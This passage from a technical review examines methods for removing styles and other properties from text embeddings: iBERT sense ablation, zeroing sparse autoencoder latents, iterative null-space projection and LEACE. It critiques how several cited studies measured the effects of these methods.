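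Δ_y can be near zero even if removing sense 1 leaves the encoder unable to distinguish formal from informal sentences. This could happen if the text-emoji sentences had no formality signal in sense 1 to lose, because their distance to the informal centroid might then hardly change.

The formula can also give a false positive. In the data of Patel and colleagues, text emojis and graphical emojis are separate styles, but the negative examples of both have the label "No Emojis". A removal that makes ":-D" sentences look like sentences without emojis should therefore bring them closer to the centroids of both sets of negative examples. The formula counts movement toward the text-emoji centroid as success and movement toward the graphical-emoji centroid as collateral change.

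The problem probably extends well beyond emojis. The negative examples for metaphor, humour, sarcasm, misspellings and number substitution are mostly ordinary sentences, so their centroids may lie close together. If they do, making an unusual sentence more ordinary would move it closer to many of them. This could account for much of the 22% to 41% fall, and some of that fall may be what a successful edit should produce. The recalculation refutes the claim that non-target distances hardly change, but it doesn't measure how much damage the removals did.

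Using unedited centroids adds another distortion. Suppose two sentences have the same embedding, (1, 1), so their cosine distance is 0, and the removed sense supplies the first coordinate. Removing the sense from only one of them gives (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 0.29 apart, although the sense never distinguished the sentences. Removing it from both would leave their distance at 0. All eight senses contribute to every text in iBERT, so some of the growth in short distances may come from this mismatch.

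Anand and colleagues' remark about senses 6 and 7 therefore rests on weak evidence. A negative Δ_y means that relative distances grew, not that separation was lost. Senses 2 and 3 also have negative averages, and sense 3's (−4.3%) is further from zero than sense 7's (−2.6%). Sense 3's assigned styles are lower case and misspellings, which are hard to describe as carrying meaning. Senses 6 and 7 may well encode content, but these figures give little reason to single them out.

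### Concentrated, but not isolated

The target reductions are more convincing than the non-target ones. The reported figures and those calculated from the means differ by at most about five points, so averaging percentages makes little difference here. If removing a sense only disturbed the embeddings at random, the distances would probably not fall this way. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to both the sentence's embedding and the centroid, so adding it pushes the cosine distance toward 1, which would increase most of the distances in the table. The removals instead reduced the average target distance in every group, so the senses do contain systematic differences between the positive and negative examples.

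The senses vary widely in how much they contribute. Sense 1 accounts for more than half of the distance for its group, while removing sense 7 barely affects determiners and certainty. The styles in the pictures also show larger effects than their group averages. Removing sense 4 reduces the distance by 67% for nominalizations, but the group's average is 46.3%, which implies a reduction of only about 26% for function words, the other style in the group.

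Sense 3 has the largest percentage reduction but still the longest remaining distance, 0.469. After the removal, lower-case and misspelled sentences are still further from their negative centroids, on average, than the target sentences of senses 4, 5 and 7 were before it.

The results for lower case are direct evidence against isolation. In Anand and colleagues' figure, removing sense 7 reduces the distance between lower-case and normally capitalised sentences by 70%. The table instead assigns lower case to sense 3, together with misspellings, and gives an average reduction of 65.7% for the two. The reduction for misspellings can't exceed 100%, so the one for lower case must be at least 31%. Removing either sense therefore brings lower-case sentences substantially closer to normally capitalised ones, which means at least two senses carry information about lower case.

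The percentages may understate what a removal achieves, because the negative examples don't all sit on their own centroid. If their average distance from it is 0.15, for example, positive examples that have become indistinguishable from them will also lie about 0.15 away. The fall from 0.336 to 0.168 for sense 4 halves the total distance, but it would remove about nine tenths of the excess over 0.15. The table doesn't give the negative examples' own distances, so readers can't tell how close each removal came to this limit.

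The table also lacks error margins. If Anand and colleagues used the synthetic test set, which has ten pairs per style, the figures for a group of two styles are based on 20 positive sentences. The results come from a single team, and iBERT is not among the eight style encoders in the main results of Rivera Soto and colleagues' benchmark.

### Missing tests

The encoder may still contain the information even if the distance is shorter. To find out, a researcher would remove the sense from both positive and negative examples, train a new probe on what is left and test it on other sentences. Anand and colleagues report no such test.

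Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods substantially reduced the bias by their inventors' own measure, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected it, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover the information from them. Removing one sense from iBERT is likely to leave similar traces of styles such as emoji use, on which all eight senses score highly.

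The experiment also needs a control that removes something else of similar size. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used one in *Amnesic Probing*, where they removed grammatical information from the language model BERT. They trained linear probes to find the directions that carried a property, projected those directions out, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. For the control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

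Removing 738 directions for dependency labels, which describe the grammatical links between words, lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the loss evidently came from the number of directions removed, and the drop is weak evidence that BERT relies on the labels. The evidence is stronger for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, because accuracy fell to 62% after the targeted removal but only to 90% after the random one.

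*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original removal method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. For dependency labels, accuracy was 9% after targeted removal and 5% after random removal. Another method, which removes just one direction per class (41 here), reduced accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%.

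Another sense would be a more demanding control for iBERT than a random vector. If removing sense 5 brought sarcastic sentences as close to sincere ones as removing sense 2 does, the reduction of about 40% for sense 2's group would be weak evidence of where iBERT stores sarcasm. Anand and colleagues could have removed each of the eight senses in turn for all 40 styles and reported the 320 results. Their visual control covers two of these combinations, capitals without sense 0 and capitals without sense 2. It doesn't show capitals without sense 1, the one they associate with capitals. Since every sense scores highly on capitals, the sentences might have stayed separate there too.

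They also did not test whether the edited embeddings keep their content. This would be easy with the synthetic data, because every positive example has a negative paraphrase. A researcher could measure how often a sentence, such as one about a leather handbag, is closer to its own paraphrase than to negative examples about other subjects, before and after removing a sense. The test would also address Anand and colleagues' suspicion that senses 6 and 7 carry meaning. If they do, removing them should make the paraphrases harder to find than removing the other senses does.

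## Removing latents of a sparse autoencoder

iBERT needs its own architecture, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split the embeddings of encoders that were not designed for ablation. An SAE also has thousands of latents, compared with iBERT's eight senses, which makes it more plausible that a single latent represents only sarcasm or only capital letters. So far, researchers have mostly used SAEs to remove topics and languages from text embeddings, and most of the evidence about style comes from models that generate text.

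### How an SAE splits an embedding

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the output of E5, a text encoder for search whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Their SAE has 12,288 latents, and each latent *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ in embedding space. It processes an embedding *x* in three steps:

1. The SAE's encoder subtracts a fixed vector *b* and takes the dot product with every direction: pᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b).
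2. The top-k rule keeps the *k* = 32 largest positive values and sets all the others to zero. The results, zᵢ, are the latents' activations.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds everything up: x̂ = b + Σ zᵢwᵢ.

Shin and Kim's SAE uses the same directions in the first and third steps. Many other SAEs learn separate sets for the encoder and decoder.

Training adjusts the directions and *b* to make the reconstruction x̂ resemble *x*. The loss is

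L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·L_aux, with α = 0.1.

The second term trains dead latents, which never become active, to predict the part of *x* that the active latents missed. Fewer than 1% of the latents were dead at the end of training.

The training data were 3.8 million unlabeled sentences from Wikipedia, and the loss has no term for style or any other concept. The hope is that an SAE with only 32 active latents per sentence will do best if each latent represents something that recurs across many sentences. Shin and Kim's SAE explains 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings, so the sum of its squared errors is 7.4% of the sum of the embeddings' squared distances from their average.

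To find out what the latents represent, Shin and Kim gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the sentences that activated each latent most. They asked it to label the latent, or to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had nothing in common. Most of the labels describe topics, but a few concern form. One latent responds to sentences with "there is", and another to phrases that introduce a quotation. A third responds to the word "Ajax", whether it means the football club, the warship or the Greek hero.

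### Setting a latent to zero

To remove latent *i*, a researcher sets zᵢ to zero before decoding, which gives

x̂′ = x̂ − zᵢwᵢ.

This changes only the texts on which the latent is active. Deleting one of iBERT's senses, by contrast, changes every text.

Zeroing a latent removes only that latent's contribution to the reconstruction, while projecting out its direction also removes whatever other latents contribute along that direction. Suppose that *b* is zero and two latents, with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both have an activation of 1. The reconstruction is then (1.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first latent leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a component of 0.6 along w₁. If the SAE encoded this vector again, the first latent could become active again. Projecting out w₁ would also remove the second latent's component along w₁, leaving (0, 0.8).

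There is also the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Replacing *x* with x̂′ removes the latent and the error together, so a researcher who sees a change can't tell which of the two caused it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this problem by adding the error back:

x′ = x̂′ + e = x − zᵢwᵢ.

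The SAE's reconstruction error can easily be larger than the change from removing one latent. If the 32 active latents in Shin and Kim's SAE contributed equally and along perpendicular directions, each would account for about 2.9% of the variance, while the error accounts for 7.4%.

Another way to deal with the error is to measure its effect. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *LANGSAE EDITING*, where they removed language identity from the embeddings of two multilingual encoders. Like style, language can change while a text's meaning stays the same. The encoders were meant to find relevant passages in any language, but tended to rank those in the query's language higher. For Chinese queries, the top 20 results of one encoder, multilingual E5, included 17 irrelevant Chinese passages on average. Zeroing the latents associated with language reduced this to about five.

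As a control, Kim and colleagues also passed the embeddings through the SAE without zeroing anything. The table shows a measure of search quality, nDCG@20, which is 1 when all relevant passages are at the top:

| Encoder and test set | Original embeddings | Reconstruction only | Language latents zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, Belebele | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Multilingual E5, XQuAD | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.861 |
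| Jina v3, Belebele | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0.543 |
| Jina v3, XQuAD | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.756 |

Reconstruction accounts for only about 5% of the improvement for multilingual E5, but more than 80% of a much smaller improvement for Jina on XQuAD. Without the control, a reader would have credited all of Jina's improvement to the removal of language identity.

Adding the error back has a drawback too, because the error may contain information about the target style. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centroids of sarcastic and sincere sentences, and let bars denote averages over each group. Since every embedding is b + Σ zᵢwᵢ + e, the gap between the centroids is

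μ₊ − μ₋ = Σ (z̄ᵢ₊ − z̄ᵢ₋)wᵢ + (ē₊ − ē₋).

Zeroing a latent removes only its own term. If the two groups have different average reconstruction errors, part of the gap remains even after every latent is zeroed. This is plausible for style, because an SAE trained to minimise squared error can ignore a faint signal with little increase in its loss. Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how much each latent contributes to a style gap before zeroing any.

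### Steering a search away from a topic

Shin and Kim do not add the error back. In their main example, the query is a sentence about updated safety guidelines that apply only to operators of heavy machinery. E5's top results are about workplace safety. When they zero a latent labelled "Industrial Safety", the original top result falls to ninth place, and sentences about regulations move up, including one on compulsory rest breaks for drivers and another on permits for film crews.

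Three more examples follow the same pattern. Zeroing a latent for jumping shifted a query about a long-jump record toward Olympic records in general. Removing "Bridge Infrastructure" from a query about a delayed bridge brought up other construction delays, and removing "Climate Change Awareness" from a query about carbon tax credits brought up other policy changes.

These examples are encouraging because the new search results fit what is left of each query. Shin and Kim also claim that zeroing removes concepts "without affecting other semantic components", but they don't measure this. One test would be whether the edited query about safety guidelines still represents heavy machinery as strongly as before. All four examples concern topics, so they don't show whether an SAE can remove a style.

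Judging by the similarity scores, the edits seem to have done more than remove a concept. After Shin and Kim zeroed the latent for jumping, the query's cosine similarity to a sentence about Mike Powell, the world record holder in the long jump, rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495. The top scores also rose in all three other examples. Zeroing a latent and dropping the reconstruction error probably both remove some of what is specific to the query, which makes it more like an average sentence. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) is 0.80. Deleting the 0.5 from the first vector raises it to 0.89, although the two vectors have nothing new in common. Reconstructing the query without zeroing any latent would have shown how much of the reranking came from dropping the error.

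Shin and Kim's other evidence that the latents represent separate concepts is that their directions are nearly perpendicular. The average absolute cosine similarity between them is 0.041, which is low for 12,288 latents in 1,024 dimensions. At most 1,024 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, and random directions would average about 0.025.

But the figure is an average over 75 million pairs, so it can be low even if every latent has a few close neighbours. Twenty neighbours with a similarity of 0.5 would add less than 0.001 to a latent's average similarity with all the others. These neighbours matter most in an ablation, because they can preserve what the researcher wanted to remove.

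### One property, many latents

Such neighbours are common in SAEs. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of several sizes on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science. They matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar direction. They found feature splitting, in which one latent in the smaller SAE corresponds to several in the larger one, each covering a narrower subject.

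Most of their latents represent scientific topics, but some represent humorous writing. If style latents split in the same way, a small SAE might have one latent for informal language, and a larger SAE might have separate ones for slang, abbreviations and missing capitals. Zeroing any one of these would leave the others. The researcher chooses the size of the SAE, so the number of latents for a property isn't a fact about the text encoder.

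O'Neill and colleagues also found families of latents within a single SAE, in which a broad "parent" latent is active alongside several narrower "children". Zeroing the parent doesn't switch off the children, whose directions may still contain some of the broader property. In a related effect called absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of the broader one. For example, a latent for informal language might stay inactive on texts containing "lol" because a separate latent for "lol" already covers them. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that an inactive latent doesn't prove the property is absent.

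Removing more latents can solve this problem, but it is easy to remove too many. Kim and colleagues began with the latents active on at least 99.9% of the texts in a language. Zeroing only those unique to the text's own language lowered the search score slightly, from 0.536 for the original embeddings to 0.518. Zeroing the latents shared by several languages as well raised the score to 0.653. When they lowered the threshold to 99.7%, which added more latents, the score fell to 0.482. At 99.5% it was 0.087, so the embeddings were nearly useless for search.

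The SAE has 262,144 latents, and an average text activates about 3,457 of them. That is more than the 1,024 dimensions of the embedding, so the active directions cannot be linearly independent. The same embedding could be written as many different sums of these directions, so how much of it is attributed to any one latent depends partly on the SAE.

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) combine several latents into one direction and project it out of the original embedding. They choose the latents whose values before thresholding differ most between two labelled groups, then fit a classifier to those values. They remove the direction v = Σ cᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the encoder's direction for latent *i* and cᵢ is that latent's weight in the classifier. After the projection, no embedding has a component along *v*, so this particular classifier can no longer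 distinguish the groups. Zeroing latents does not guarantee this, as the two-latent example showed. The projection also leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged, including most of the reconstruction error.

Bărbălau and colleagues tested this on embeddings of photographs, from which they wanted to remove gender. They searched the edited embeddings and compared the gender mix of the results with that of the whole collection. They also measured how well a classifier recognised hair colour in the group where it did worst, with 0.5 as the chance level:

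| Method | Gender imbalance in results (lower is better) | Hair-colour recognition |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing latents | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection with decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection with encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Encoder directions, with interpolation | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Projection with encoder directions removed more of the imbalance than zeroing the same latents and did less damage to hair-colour recognition. The interpolated version, which adjusts the encoder weights to protect such tasks, avoided almost all of the damage but lost more than half of the improvement in balance. The method may well work for text styles, but these experiments didn't test that. It also needs labelled groups, so it loses the main attraction of an SAE, finding features without labels.

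### A test with four known properties

If each latent has its own narrow job, changing one latent should affect one property. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on sentences whose relevant properties they knew exactly. A program generated the sentences from a grammar and recorded four properties of each:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
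- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

"The event was explained in the recent report", for example, is a news sentence in the passive voice and past tense, with neutral sentiment. The training set had 382,884 sentences and the test set had 1,007. Mueller and colleagues could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

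They fed the sentences to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations, the vectors that a model computes inside its layers. The latents looked well separated as detectors, since most helped to predict only one of the four properties. But each property was spread over many latents. Probes limited to a set number of latents kept improving until they had at least ten, and with one kind of SAE they were still improving at 50.

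To test control, Mueller and colleagues estimated which latent had the most influence on each value, such as "passive" or "science". They set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data and added the reconstruction error back. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the predicted probability of every value changed. They define the selectivity of a latent as

selectivity = |change in the latent's own value| / Σ |change in each unrelated value|,

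with all changes measured in log probability. The sum leaves out other values of the same property, since making a sentence more passive has to make it less active. The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of SAE. The correlation is the one between two values in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
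|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no fixed number of active latents) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Apart from one outlier of 0.62, the averages lie between 0.25 and 0.33, so the intended effect was a quarter to a third as large as all the side effects together. The side effects are a sum over seven to nine other values, so a latent that affected every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The typical latent therefore changed its own value roughly two to three times as much as the average unrelated value. A few latents did much better, and the best scored 2.74.

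Correlations in the SAE's training data explain little of this, since raising them from 0.1 to 0.9 usually made hardly any difference. The grammar may explain some of it, because many of its phrases express two properties at once. For example, "the evil sorcerer" is both fantasy and negative. A latent for such phrases would affect both properties even if fantasy and negative sentiment were uncorrelated overall.

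Mueller and colleagues then changed two latents at once. The effect on a property's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. This sum predicted the actual changes with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1.00 is a perfect prediction. They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces, meaning non-overlapping parts of the activation space, even though each latent affects several properties.

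A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one latent changes only the first coordinate of a vector and another changes only the second. If later layers compute sentiment as x₁ + 0.4x₂ and tense as 0.5x₁ + x₂, each latent changes both properties. The effects still add exactly, because neither latent changes the other's effect. To affect sentiment alone, a latent would have to move the vector in a direction that leaves the computed tense unchanged, and being perpendicular to another latent doesn't ensure this.

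The R² values are also weak evidence that the subspaces are separate. In the same example, two latents that both changed the first coordinate would have additive effects too, even though they overlap completely. The result does establish that the latents hardly interact, which makes their combined effects predictable.

The low selectivity is a reason to doubt that the nearly perpendicular directions in Shin and Kim's SAE ensure clean removals, but we can't infer from it how large the side effects would be in a text encoder. Pythia and Gemma are generative models, and the edits passed through further layers before the probes measured their effects, whereas an edit to a finished embedding passes through none. Mueller and colleagues also raised latents far above their normal range. Ablation sets them to zero, the value they already have on most texts, and this gentler change may have milder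 side effects.

### Style features in models that write

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, removed style latents, though not from the model itself. They added an adapter, a small trainable network, to the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the chat model Gemma 2. The adapter raises or lowers SAE latents and is trained to make the model favour the better-rated of two answers. A language model sorted the latents by their descriptions. "Style" covered punctuation, lists and other formatting, while "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty and safety.

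The adapter relied heavily on style. When Ferrao and colleagues cancelled its changes to style latents in the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Cancelling its changes to alignment latents raised the loss only to 2.63. In the larger model, cancelling the style changes raised the loss by 0.75 and cancelling the alignment changes raised it by 0.21, but cancelling both raised it by 1.64, well above the sum of the two. Mueller and colleagues found near-perfect additivity for pairs of latents, but this evidently doesn't extend to these groups of thousands.

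Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change style latents at all. The table gives percentage scores on a test of truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and a test of school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Model | Version | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Without adapter | 55.8 | 53.5 |
| | Full adapter | 56.1 | 7.1 |
| | Adapter without style latents | 60.1 | 2.0 |
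| 9 billion parameters | Without adapter | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| | Full adapter | 62.1 | 0.0 |
| | Adapter without style latents | 62.8 | 18.6 |

Blocking style latents lowered the smaller model's mathematics score and raised the larger model's. Ferrao and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement. In their view, the smaller model's style latents also serve other purposes, including reasoning, while the larger model's are more separate.

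This is possible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. The models kept their own style latents, and only the adapter lost access to them. The new adapters could also learn to use other latents instead, so the scores reflect both the removal and whatever the adapters learned in its place. Every adapter had already ruined most of the model's mathematical ability, which makes the differences between the adapters hard to interpret. The safest conclusion is that blocking a group of features labelled "style" can affect abilities with no obvious connection to style, and that the effect can have opposite signs in two models of the same family.

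In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) reports an even stranger result from ablating individual neurons rather than SAE latents. The study compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on an imitation by GPT-4, then zeroed 50 neurons that distinguished the two texts well. The style score of the model's writing rose by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997, although it should have fallen if these neurons produced literary style.

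The result deserves little weight. The model wrote from only three prompts, and the direction of the effect varied. Zeroing one neuron lowered the score by 13%, and zeroing neurons across four layers lowered it by 21%. The paper also gives the largest difference between the two texts as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. It reports cutting a 14,000-word story into 156 overlapping pieces, but the method it describes would yield about 50.

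### Detecting a property without controlling it

There is much better evidence for Enkhbayar's general point that a unit can detect a property without producing it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied SAE latents in four language models. In one example, Gemma-2-9B continued a sentence about the language commonly spoken in Turkey and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's output across many prompts. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was smaller.

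A coordinate can be associated with a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two coordinates of a vector are equal in every natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output. We can't tell from natural text which coordinate matters, because the two never differ there.

Guo and colleagues turn this into a general proof. Let F(x) be a model's output for the activation *x*, and let ζ be a direction in which the observed activations never vary. For any observed activation x₁, the function

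G(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

has exactly the same value as F for every observed activation. But if an ablation changes the activation by Δ, the effect predicted by G differs from the effect predicted by F by ζ·Δ. This difference can have any size and either sign unless Δ is perpendicular to every such direction. Correlations, probes and differences between group averages all depend only on observed activations and outputs, so none of them can settle which function is right. In practice, researchers can look inside the model and calculate its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate changes.

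For linear probes, Guo and colleagues split the gap between the predicted effect and the gradient-based one into three parts:

- **Curvature.** A probe fits one straight line across many texts, but the model's response to a small change may have a different slope.
- **Omitted variables.** In natural texts, other coordinates change along with the latent. An ablation changes the latent's contribution and leaves the others as they are.
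- **Varying edits.** Zeroing a latent is a larger edit on texts where it is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive on exactly those texts.

Across the four models, among ablations that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probes did so in only 17% to 35%. Guessing would do better than the probes, but Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probes read only the last position of the prompt, so they predicted no change for any latent active only at earlier positions. The comparison therefore overstates how often the probes predicted the wrong direction, but not how often they failed to predict an effect.

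Natural correlations between style and topic make this problem worse. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to find properties that occur together in large text collections. Latents for offensive language tended to be active in the same internet comments as latents for race, gender and religion. A researcher comparing offensive and inoffensive comments to find an offensiveness latent could easily pick a latent for one of these topics instead, and zeroing it would remove content.

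The gap between detecting a style and controlling it is easier to deal with in a finished text embedding than inside a language model. A language model's later layers can transform an edit in complicated ways, but the cosine similarity between two embeddings follows from a known formula. Researchers who know a latent's activation and direction can therefore calculate exactly how removing it will change the distance between any two sentences they have encoded, instead of guessing from how well the latent detects a style.

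## Removing a direction fitted with labels

The senses of iBERT and the latents of an SAE are fixed before a researcher chooses a style to remove, so none of them may match it. A supervised method instead fits a direction to texts labelled for that style, such as polite and impolite texts, and projects it out of every embedding. This can remove everything that a linear probe would use to tell the two groups apart, which deleting a single sense or latent rarely does. But the direction picks up every difference between the labelled groups, including formality if the polite texts are also more formal.

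### Projecting out one probe after another

One projection is seldom enough. A probe's weights give one direction that separates the groups, and after its removal a newly trained probe can often find another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe with weights *w*₁ to predict the property from the embeddings.
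2. Project every embedding onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors with *w*₁·*x* = 0. The probe now gives the same answer for every text.
3. Train a new probe on the projected embeddings and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common value.

For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension of the embedding.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on word embeddings, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%, so the labels evidently led INLP to cues that people would not have thought of. However, a small neural network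 still identified the group 85.0% of the time after 35 rounds, because INLP removes only what linear probes can use.

Another of their experiments removed a property of style. They trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones, then used INLP to remove dialect (African American or Standard American English) from its hidden layer. Half of all the tweets were in each dialect, but the researchers varied how closely dialect and sentiment went together:

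| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Share of sad tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | Sentiment accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Removing dialect barely lowered sentiment accuracy when the two were unrelated, but lowered it by 17 points when they were strongly correlated. Some of that drop is expected, because in the last row dialect alone would predict sentiment with 80% accuracy. The network could use it as a shortcut, which a successful removal should take away. Accuracy should then fall to about 0.75, as in the balanced data. It fell to 0.67, so INLP probably also removed some real information about sentiment.

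### What else a probe picks up

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use features correlated with its target even when the target's own features already give 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training texts. If a correlated feature helps separate those nearest texts, giving it some weight widens the margin.

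Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding measures sarcasm and the second measures humour. Two sarcastic texts lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two sincere ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the sarcastic texts from the sincere ones with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out this probe's direction moves the sarcastic texts to (0, 0) and (2, −2) and the sincere ones to (0, 0) and (−2, 2). Sarcasm is still partly readable, and some of the information about humour is gone. The second coordinate now equals the first with its sign reversed, so no further projection can remove the rest of one property without removing the rest of the other.

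To test this on real encoders, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the property being removed. One was a sentiment classifier trained only on tweets with the same dialect label, so relying on dialect would not help it. Removing dialect should therefore have left its accuracy unchanged, but INLP eventually pushed the accuracy below 60% whenever dialect and sentiment were correlated in the data used for the removal. Stopping INLP early is not a safe fix, because in a synthetic task about number words, where the unwanted property was sentence length, a classifier relied more on length after several rounds than it had before the first.

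Removing a property with INLP can also remove features correlated with it. This is a serious problem for amnesic probing, in which Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT and took worse word prediction as evidence that BERT relies on them. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers also perform worse after the removal of properties they don't use. Removing random directions as a control does not rule this out, because random directions are not especially likely to contain the correlated features.

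A second control by Elazar and colleagues partly addresses the objection. After removing a property, they supplied its correct labels as extra input and retrained the output layer. For coarse parts of speech, this raised word prediction accuracy to 97%, slightly above its original level, so the labels made up for whatever INLP had removed. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 74%, which suggests that INLP had removed much other information. The control can understate unrelated damage, though, because retraining can compensate for some of it.

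Amnesic probing is more convincing when a removal has no effect. A linear probe on BERT's embeddings detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. BERT's output layer therefore doesn't seem to depend on it, even though a probe can detect it easily.

### LEACE: equal averages with the smallest change

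INLP needs many rounds because each probe finds only one separating direction, which may not be the most useful one to remove. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that removes all linearly predictive information about a property in one step. The formula builds on the concept of linear guardedness. Embeddings linearly guard a property if no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. The paper's main theorem is that **linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean embedding**.

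Suppose polite and impolite texts have the same centroid μ. A linear probe's score *w*·*x* + *b* then averages *w*·μ + *b* in both groups. With a convex loss, each group's average loss is at least as high as the loss at its average score (Jensen's inequality), so giving every text the constant score *w*·μ + *b* does at least as well as using the probe. Conversely, if the centroids differ, a probe can beat constant guessing by giving a little weight to the direction between them.

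The centroids have to be exactly equal, since a probe can amplify even a tiny gap. Equivalently, every coordinate of the embedding must have zero covariance with the labels.

So for two groups, projecting out the difference between their centroids is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as INLP did, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

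LEACE goes further and finds the smallest edit that equalises the means:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. W = (Σ^½)⁺ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels after whitening. LEACE whitens an embedding, picks out the part that correlates with the labels, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original embedding.

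If there are only two classes and Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the difference between the two centroids. The fraction is a single number for each text. LEACE moves the text along δ by that amount.

"Smallest" means the smallest average squared distance between the old and new embeddings. No other edit that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average change. The same edit is also smallest when distance is measured with any other inner product, so rescaling the coordinates would not favour a different edit.

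LEACE's projection is usually oblique because LEACE chooses the subspace for the edited embeddings that makes the edit smallest on the data. It can choose the subspace because linear guardedness determines only which directions must be removed. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but a different subspace may allow a smaller edit.

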